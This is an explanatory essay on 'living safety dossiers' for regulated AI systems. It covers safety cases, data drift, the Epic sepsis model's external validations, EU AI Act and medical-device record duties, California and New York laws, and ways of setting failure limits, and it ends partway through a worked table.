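# Living safety dossiers: keeping and assessing continuous safety evidence for regulated AI systems

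## What a living safety dossier is, and why a one-time safety file goes out of date

A living safety dossier is a developer's record of how safe its deployed AI system is. The developer states what level of safety the system reaches, supports that claim with measurements or proofs, and revises the record whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. The word "living" distinguishes the dossier from a file that a company writes once to win approval for a product and then does not update.

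The exact phrase "living safety dossier" is rare and has no known founding text. Engineers and policy researchers argue for the idea mostly under other names (living safety case, dynamic safety case, continuous assurance), and lawmakers have already made parts of it compulsory. All of these build on the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organized argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. It lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

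### Claims, evidence and rules for revision

A living dossier consists of explicit claims, evidence with its uncertainty stated, and rules for revision. For example, an invented hospital tool reads 2,000 scans a day and flags the ones with an urgent finding, so that a doctor looks at those first. Each day the hospital picks 100 of the scans at random for specialists to check. The developer's central claim is that the tool misses an urgent finding on at most 1 scan in 1,000.

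A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false. "The tool is highly accurate" hardly qualifies, since it is unclear what observation would contradict it. The failure probability is the chance that a scan from the tool's ordinary work ends in a missed urgent finding. The failure limit is the highest failure probability that the hospital will accept, here 1 in 1,000 (δ = 0.001 in formulas). A tool running exactly at that limit would miss two urgent findings a day, or about 730 a year. Statistics cannot settle whether that is tolerable, because it is a judgment about medicine and money.

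The claim also counts misses per scan, not per urgent scan, so what it implies for urgent patients depends on how many scans are urgent. If 40 of the 2,000 daily scans contain an urgent finding, two misses a day means the tool overlooks 1 urgent case in 20. If only 2 were urgent, a tool that never flagged anything would satisfy the claim. The number is therefore close to meaningless without its operational domain, meaning the inputs, users and conditions for which the developer makes the claim. For the invented tool, this might be adult chest scans from the hospital's own scanners, with the usual mix of routine and urgent patients.

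One day of the specialists' checks is weak evidence. If the tool misses exactly 1 scan in 1,000, the chance that 100 random scans contain no miss is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. If it misses 1 in 100, ten times the limit, the chance is still about 37%. The developer therefore has to pool many days of checks and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. A 95% confidence level means that the method for calculating this bound, used repeatedly, gives a wrong bound at most about one time in twenty. Readers easily confuse this with the failure limit, which concerns how often the tool errs. Neither figure accounts for findings that both the tool and the specialist overlook, which are recorded as successes.

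Rules for revision set out in advance which events put a claim in doubt and what the developer must then do. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, gives an illustrative example of a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. At release, 2% of its answers contain factual errors, and the developer's policy requires the rate to stay below 3%. Some weeks later, an automatic check of 1,000 live answers finds a rate of 5%, probably because users have moved on to topics that the documents cover badly. Exceeding the 3% limit alerts the engineers on duty, and exceeding a second limit of 4% triggers a return to the previous version of the chatbot. Zhao automates this process with a machine-readable safety case, but the principle would also work with a paper document. Because the developer set the limits and the responses before the bad measurement arrived, nobody had a chance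 to argue it away.

Other documents resemble a dossier but lack one or more of these parts. A model card briefly summarizes a model's purpose, test scores and known weaknesses. It can be accurate throughout without claiming that the model is safe enough for any use. A technical file is the set of design documents, test reports and procedures that a manufacturer assembles for a regulator. It may contain all the necessary evidence but no argument. According to Buhl and colleagues, relevant information becomes a safety case only when someone explains why it gives enough assurance.

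A one-time safety case contains the argument as it stood on the date of a decision, but it can include an expiry condition. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case in which the developer allows a margin for several things, including one year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software. The developer must prepare a new case once that margin is used up.

Some safety engineers would object that "living safety case" is redundant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) holds that a safety case has always been a through-life document, which developers maintain from the start of design until they retire the system. Safety engineers have long called cases that fall short of this "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion, or "shelf-ware". Yet *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a presentation from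 NASA's Ames Research Center, describes traditional cases as static. Engineers write them at design time to get a system into service. On the traditional view, the arguments should not need frequent updating, and an argument that has to change because of what happens in operation was invalid to begin with.

The two accounts are compatible if one describes what good practice demands and the other what engineers have commonly done. The traditional view is reasonable for a bridge, where a safety argument that needed correcting every month would be a bad one. It fits much less well with a system that its developer retrains every few months.

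### Four ways a file goes stale

The most obvious reason a one-time safety file goes out of date is that the model changes. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a paper on machine learning in autonomous systems, warns that a change to the system or its learned components can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers have already accepted. If the developer of the invented scan reader retrains it, every check that specialists made last month applies to the previous version. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* also describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case forces many others because requirements, argument, evidence and design information depend on one another. In poorly structured documents, engineers struggle to find all the changes they need to make.

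A model's inputs can change while the model stays the same, which is called drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the effect on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers trained the model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, then applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of 100 of these later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than its earlier performance implied and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. The causes of drift are hard to guess. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found shifts in hospital data after changes in the number of certain blood tests, but none after two hospitals upgraded their test for the heart protein troponin, a more obvious event to monitor.

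A safety file can also go out of date when somebody puts the same tool to a different use. In the same study, models transferred successfully from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way round. Suppose the invented scan reader catches 19 of every 20 urgent findings, and the hospital extends it to the emergency department, where 10% of scans are urgent instead of 2%. The tool still catches 19 in 20, but it now misses an urgent finding on 5 of every 1,000 emergency scans, which is five times the limit, even though nobody has changed its code.

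Finally, people may learn something that weakens old evidence even though the system and its surroundings have not changed. For example, they may discover that test scans had leaked into the training data, or that the answers treated as correct were unreliable. Something similar happened with one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation reported the model's accuracy as an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

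*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at its alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases in that study, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

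The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributing the gap to differing definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. A model that raises the alarm after antibiotics are ordered can score well on Epic's test but be of little help. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Drift therefore does not explain the gap, and the documentation was less out of date than too narrow from the start. It gave a figure without a definition of the outcome that hospitals could rely on, and it took an outside study to show how much the definition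 mattered.

Patel and colleagues found a result similar to Michigan's when they pooled three outside studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients. The pooled score was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below the range Epic reported. Scores at single sites ran from 0.54 to 0.72. In the same review, another Epic product, an index that predicts when patients will deteriorate, scored 0.79 in outside studies, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. A hospital reading the documentation had no way to tell which of Epic's figures would hold up.

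The sepsis model's inputs also shifted early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts increased by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and part of the rise in the alert rate may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Still, a dossier could name a jump of that size in advance as a re-evaluation trigger, an event that obliges the developer to reassess a claim, and the developer could detect it without knowing which patients have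 sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, better than the first version at every one. A claim about this improvement would have to state the alert threshold at each site and how predictions were counted. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when the researchers counted whole hospital stays and 0.75 when they counted single predictions over the next four hours.

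As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. Some may have had decent reasons, since the old version scored 0.84 at one of the four systems. All these scores measure how well a model sorts patients. They do not show how many patients were harmed, or whether a dossier would have prompted anyone to switch. But the documentation did lack a stated outcome and domain for the accuracy figure, and a rule for what to do when outside measurements contradicted it.

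### Where the idea comes from

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965. Fifty years later, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed dynamic safety cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* as a way to put through-life assurance into practice and manage safety proactively. They gave an example from aviation, a set of principles and a lifecycle. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) tied measurements of safety performance to the core parts of a safety case, especially its underlying risk model.

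Machine learning provided a second reason to pursue the idea, because engineers cannot foresee at design time everything a learned component will encounter. Zhao credits Langford and colleagues (2023) with the living safety case for such systems, which evolves over time to manage uncertainty. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) presented a commercial tool for self-driving vehicles that uses safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a case still hold. However, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications as scarce.

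In AI policy, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set acceptable limits for each category of risk and that developers of high-risk AI present evidence that they stay below them. Regulators would no longer have to show that a system is dangerous. The paper's precedent is nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, it suggests illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings or training, and from the developer's organization, such as its information security and its capacity to respond to emergencies.

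Those sample limits don't specify a period or scope, so it is unclear whether 1 in 100,000 applies per year, per model or for all time. These would be very different requirements. Buhl and colleagues include a period in their own sample, which defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use a "deployment window", the period for which a developer seeks permission to operate. The developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe within the window falls below a threshold, for example 0.1%, and an extension requires a fresh assessment. The paper also recommends that auditors keep checking during the window and revoke certification if new evidence undermines the case, so the developer would have to keep proving that the system is safe.

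This approach is harder to apply to catastrophic risks than to the invented scan reader. The hospital can count missed findings, because at the failure limit one turns up in its daily sample about every ten days. Nobody can estimate a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes, so a developer has to argue from indirect evidence, such as the model's failure at tasks that any route to the disaster would require. That argument can go out of date in all the same ways, but the developer has no daily sample of failures that would show when it has.

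## Which safety records the law already requires developers to keep current

Laws in Europe and the United States already require some AI developers to keep safety records and update them, though no law requires the whole dossier. The broadest of these laws, the EU AI Act of 2024, puts most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates and that an outside body must assess, such as many medical devices. The invented scan reader would be high-risk because it is a medical device.

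### When the European duties start

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation enacting the delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Providers of Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and providers of AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The main reasons legislators gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess the systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

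The amended Act also largely exempts systems that are already on the market. If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a given type and model before the start date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, provided that it does not significantly change the design. The developer of the invented scan reader could launch in July 2028, leave the model unchanged and never have to produce the technical file that the AI Act requires, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include a tool sold to public hospitals. The exemption gives developers a reason not to retrain their models, which leaves the models more time to become outdated. The amending regulation does not settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

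The start date for post-market monitoring, the legal duty to collect and analyse evidence about a product after it is on sale, is less clear. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX, whose general start date was 2 August 2026, so read literally the duty already applies. But the duty exists to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not apply yet, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed. The more sensible reading is probably that monitoring starts when those provisions do. A cautious developer would start earlier anyway, since it will need the data.

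Some of the AI Act's duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. It can limit the articles on technical documentation, logging and retention, among others, but not the article on post-market monitoring.

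### The technical file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system complies with the Act, clearly enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess. A notified body is an independent organization that a government has designated to assess products. A manufacturer whose product also falls under another EU product law keeps a single file for both. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

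*Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, lists the minimum contents. Several of them correspond to parts of a living dossier:

- the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- the metrics the provider used for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why they suit the system;
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
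- test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
- changes the provider has made during the system's life, and any changes it has planned in advance;
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

For the hypothetical scan reader, a good file would give the failure probability for adult chest scans overall, then for older patients or for each kind of scanner. The signatures also matter because they link each test result to a person and a date. Planned changes go in a separate entry with their own test reports, which is similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's advance approval of changes.

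The Act is much vaguer about revision. It requires the file to be kept "up to date" but sets no deadline, and neither Article 11 nor Annex IV lists events that oblige the provider to reopen it. Annex IV also requires the "degrees of accuracy" but not their uncertainty. A developer could report that its tool missed no urgent findings in 100 scans without giving an interval to show how high the true miss rate might be. An assessor can ask for that interval, but the list does not prompt the developer to supply it.

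### Logs, and how long the evidence survives

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organization using the system. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems decide which events are relevant.

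If a log shows only that the invented scan reader processed scan 1,407 at 9:12 and raised no flag, nobody can tell from it whether the reader missed a finding. To count failures, the developer also needs the specialist's answer for the same scan, the version of the model that read it and proof that the hospital chose the scan at random. Article 12 requires none of these by name for a medical tool, so a developer who leaves them out may have a lawful log but be unable to calculate a failure probability.

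Retention periods differ widely. The law firm Taylor Wessing puts the minimum for logs at six months. *Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets ten years for the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any changes and decisions by notified bodies, and the provider's declaration that the system conforms to EU law. In six months the invented hospital would read about 365,000 scans, and specialists would check about 18,000 of them. If the developer then deleted the logs, the file could still contain, for another nine and a half years, a failure probability that nobody could recalculate. Annex IV partly closes this gap, because test logs belong in the ten-year file. Developers would be safest treating the specialists' daily checks as test records from the start.

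The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market. Continued use does not restart them, so the duty can expire while a hospital is still using the system to read scans. Each member state decides how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt.

Access to these records is limited. The provider keeps the file available to national authorities, and notified bodies see it when they assess the system. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. Patients and outside researchers have no general right to read the file. The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and may order the company to retain data beyond the normal periods. This arrangement excludes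 medical devices and other regulated products.

### Monitoring after sale

Much of the duty to keep the technical documentation current comes from *Article 72* of the EU AI Act. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

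Waiting for complaints would not satisfy this duty. If the scan reader misses a finding, the patient and the doctor may never learn that the tool could have caught it, so complaints would undercount missed findings. Having specialists check a random sample would avoid that problem, but Article 72 doesn't require it. The article says only that data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. It offers no solution for a developer whose customers refuse to share results, so contracts will have to address this.

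The original Act required the Commission to set a mandatory common template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organization, and a scan reader and a recruitment tool do need different measurements. But authorities may receive plans that they cannot easily compare, even from companies selling nearly identical products. A medical device maker can include the AI Act's monitoring in the plan it already keeps under device law, as long as the result protects people equally well.

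### The Model Report

The clearest rules on revision apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires them to write a Model Report before putting such a model on the market.

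In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including what safety margin it has allowed. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are validity conditions, though they are not called that, and the other European records contain no equivalent. The developer must also supply all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from independent evaluators, and an outline of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

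A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples:

- one of the stated conditions has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or more computing power at the time of use;
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way;
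- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings suggest that the risk assessment was materially wrong, for example because better tests have appeared.

A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If it learns of a problem in some other way, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report containing the justification and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. Each update carries a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.

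The developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among the most capable it has on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

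The exception for unchanged models is the hardest to defend, because users can find new ways to misuse a model that has not changed. A developer that noticed such misuse would still have to update the report, since a material change in use is on the list of examples. But a fixed date makes developers check even when they have noticed nothing. The best defence of the exception is that the code separately requires continuous monitoring, and that a report rewritten every six months with no new content would soon become the kind of unused document that safety engineers complain about. A widely used older model may also drop out of the six-month rule once its developer has released something better.

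Developers must report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Once a developer knows that its model was directly or indirectly involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep incident records for at least five years, and detailed documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten.

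The AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive details from it.

Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models, order recalls and fine developers. Article 101 of the Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Model Report is therefore the only AI-specific European record described here that a regulator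 can already enforce with fines.

### Medical devices

Even before 2028, makers of medical AI must write periodic safety update reports under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which governs medical devices. Each report summarizes what the manufacturer has learned since the device went on sale, including its conclusions on benefit and risk, the number of devices sold and, where practicable, how often people use them. Manufacturers must update the report at least once a year for devices in the higher risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for those in class IIa. The invented scan reader would probably belong in class IIb, since a missed urgent finding could seriously harm a patient. Its developer would have to make the report available to the notified body and, on request, to national authorities. The developer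 would also have to keep the technical documentation available for ten years after the last device goes on the market, a longer-lasting duty than the AI Act's.

A yearly report is too slow to warn of a new failure. Suppose the scan reader starts missing an urgent finding on 1 scan in 100 the day after its developer files a report. At 2,000 scans a day, it would miss about 7,300 findings before the next report. Device law therefore also requires faster reporting. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within days, and they must report a statistically significant rise in less serious ones if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer specifies in advance the expected frequency of these less serious incidents and the statistical method for detecting a rise, which makes this duty an early legal example of a re-evaluation trigger. It works only if somebody detects the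 failures. The specialists' daily sample would reveal them far sooner than incident reports from doctors who do not know what the tool overlooked.

Britain's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body, made recommendations in September 2026, but they do not in themselves place any duty on developers.

### California and New York

American states have concentrated on catastrophic risk from the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage such risks. The law defines these developers as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. By the time they release a new or substantially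 modified model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of its catastrophic risks. If they redact anything, they must keep the full text for five years. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the European code does but to revise less, because they need not update the report on a model unless they change the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

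### Which duties require a living record or a numerical limit

| Record | When the developer must revise it | Who can see it | Minimum retention | Does the law set a maximum failure probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical file, with monitoring plan | Continuously, with no stated deadline | National authorities and notified bodies | 10 years from market entry | No |
| AI Act logs | Recorded automatically | Authorities on request | 6 months | No |
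| Model Report under the EU code | Before releasing a deliberate change; otherwise within a reasonable time; every 6 months for top models, with exceptions | AI Office; public summary where necessary | 10 years for the underlying documentation | No; the developer defines risk tiers |
| EU medical device safety report | Every year or every 2 years, depending on risk class | Notified body; authorities on request | 10 years after the last sale | No |
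| California framework and model reports | Framework reviewed yearly; model report on release or substantial modification | The public, with redactions | 5 years for redacted material | No |

The Model Report comes closest to a living safety dossier. It contains a justification, the conditions under which the justification fails, and the events that require the developer to review it. The technical file and monitoring plan could together do the same, but only if the developer adds review triggers that the AI Act doesn't specify.

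None of these laws sets a maximum probability of failure, so the claim that no major AI framework sets a numerical safety limit is correct in that sense. The laws use numbers for other purposes. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations determine which developers must comply. California defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it does not state how improbable such an incident must be. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers for the main systemic risks, but developers choose the boundaries themselves and define the tiers mostly by what a model can do. Developers may also express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate".

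The law sometimes requires developers to choose a number, so the claim goes too far if it means that they never have to. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. From August 2028, the developer of the invented scan reader would need something like its limit of 1 in 1,000, unless the Commission decides that device law already provides equivalent protection. The developer could instead propose 1 in 100 and document that limit just as thoroughly.

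There is a good argument for leaving the number out of the statute. How strict a limit of 1 in 1,000 is depends on how many scans are urgent, so no single figure could suit every medical tool, let alone recruitment software. Technical standards for particular products could set more sensible limits, but the EU is still waiting for those standards. Until they arrive, the developer proposes a limit, and a notified body or an authority has to decide case by case whether it is strict enough.

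## Deciding what the dossier must show: system boundaries, limits and expiry conditions

Before measuring anything, a developer that has to propose its own failure limit must also decide what belongs to the system, which harms and inputs the claim covers, and when the claim expires. Otherwise nobody can tell what a test result proves.

### The system and the harm

The model is the easiest part of an AI system to test, but nobody uses a model on its own. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that evaluators assess the "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, safeguards and setting. A language model with excellent benchmark scores can still do damage if a company connects it to a tool that moves money and the staff who approve the payments treat approval as a formality. Nobody has yet tested Srivastava's method in practice,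 but the case for assessing the whole configured system is hard to dispute.

For the invented scan reader, a narrow boundary includes only the software that reads the image. A wide one also includes the scanner, the list that sorts the scans and the doctor who works through it. If the tool flags an urgent scan at 2 a.m. and nobody opens the list until morning, the wide system has failed even though the software worked. The developer's claim is about missed findings per scan, so it applies only to the narrow system and doesn't cover how soon a doctor acts.

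A narrow boundary is sometimes better. The developer controls the software but not the hospital's night shifts, so it can hardly promise how the staff will behave. It could limit its claim to the software and state what it assumes about the staff as a condition, for example that a doctor opens every flagged scan within an hour.

A system's boundaries are harder to draw when a company builds on somebody else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company cannot freeze the version it tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to settle who is responsible where components meet. At a minimum, the claim should name the supplier's model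 version.

Failure and harm are also different events. For one use of a system, Srivastava splits the expected loss from failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of that harm

A missed finding harms a patient only if the delay makes the illness worse. Suppose that happens in 1 of every 20 misses. At the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 scans, the invented hospital would harm one patient per 20,000 scans, or one every ten days. If its doctors fall behind and unflagged scans wait two days instead of a few hours, a larger share of misses will cause harm, even though the tool's failure probability stays the same.

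This formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure. A tool that flags scans correctly still moves other patients down the list, and someone may use it for a purpose the developer never intended. Srivastava counts these harms separately. A developer may exclude them from a claim, but it must state what it has excluded and define its terms. Google DeepMind published a safety case that does not define "severe harm", and in a separate paper it left that judgment to society. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the developer must specify the scale of harm its case covers.

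### The failure limit and its unit

Ziosi and colleagues cite limits from two other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. A hospital could copy the nuclear approach by refusing any tool that misses more than 1 finding in 1,000 scans, accepting one that misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, and demanding improvements from anything in between.

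The limit's unit also matters. The invented limit is per scan, so a hospital that doubles its workload to 4,000 scans a day can have four misses a day instead of two without exceeding it. If the hospital cares about the number of patients affected, it also needs a limit on misses per day or per year.

Srivastava proposes that developers set a limit on the failure rate before testing, and treat a claim as supported only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is no higher than the limit. A developer that tested first could choose whichever limit its results supported. At 95% confidence, supporting a limit of 1 in 10 takes 29 trials without a failure, and supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995.

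### Levy and Perl's two stages

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a first stage in which a public authority, rather than the developer, sets the failure limit δ and the input domain ε. The domain consists of the variations in format, wording or sensor noise that the system will meet in use. The developer then tests the system, using a sampling method that needs no access to the model's internals, and calculates an upper bound on its failure probability. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

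Levy and Perl choose this order because no test can reveal how many failures are acceptable. If no authority decides that number, developers decide it without saying so when they choose a training objective or judge a model ready for release. Publishing the limit lets the people it affects challenge it. It also gives the result a fixed meaning, since anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and ε and confirm or refute the certificate. They compare δ to a speed limit, through which society accepts a certain number of accidents without stating the number.

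The separation cannot be complete, because an authority that doesn't know what current tools can achieve might set a limit that no product meets. That would keep out tools that would catch findings doctors now overlook. The authority needs measurements to set a sensible limit, but they should not come only from the product it is about to judge.

Levy and Perl themselves raise a more serious objection. If the authority defines the domain badly, the certificate shows compliance with a flawed measure instead of safety in actual use. For example, the authority might specify scans with added image noise when the scan reader's real weakness is patients who move during the scan. A larger sample would measure performance on noisy images more precisely, but it would not reveal the problem with patient movement.

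One of their fallback options makes this problem worse. Their statistical guarantee requires certain confidence scores from the model to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). When researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often do not. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the domain until the assumption holds, for instance by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. They want the developer to flag the parts of the domain that remain uncertified, which helps. But users will still make typing errors, and the domain would no longer be decided publicly before the test. The authority should at least have to approve the new domain and publish its reasons.

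Operating data can help define the initial domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method that scores how well each input fits the conditions found in the data and counts inputs above a chosen score as inside the domain. The score does not measure whether a condition is dangerous, so someone still has to judge that.

### Dividing the limit among kinds of use

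A single limit can hide large differences between conditions. Levy and Perl therefore treat δ as a budget and divide it among them:

ω₁ × P(failure | ε₁) + ω₂ × P(failure | ε₂) + … ≤ δ

Each ε is one set of conditions, and its weight ω is how often the system meets them. The developer multiplies each failure probability by its weight, and the sum must not exceed δ. In the invented hospital, where δ is 0.001, the conditions could be three kinds of scan:

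| Kind of scan | Failure limit | Share at release | Contribution | Share later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.0005 | 90% | 0.00045 | 82% | 0.00041 |
| Portable scanner | 0.003 | 8% | 0.00024 | 8% | 0.00024 |
| New scanner type | 0.01 | 2% | 0.00020 | 10% | 0.00100 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.00089 | 100% | 0.00165 |

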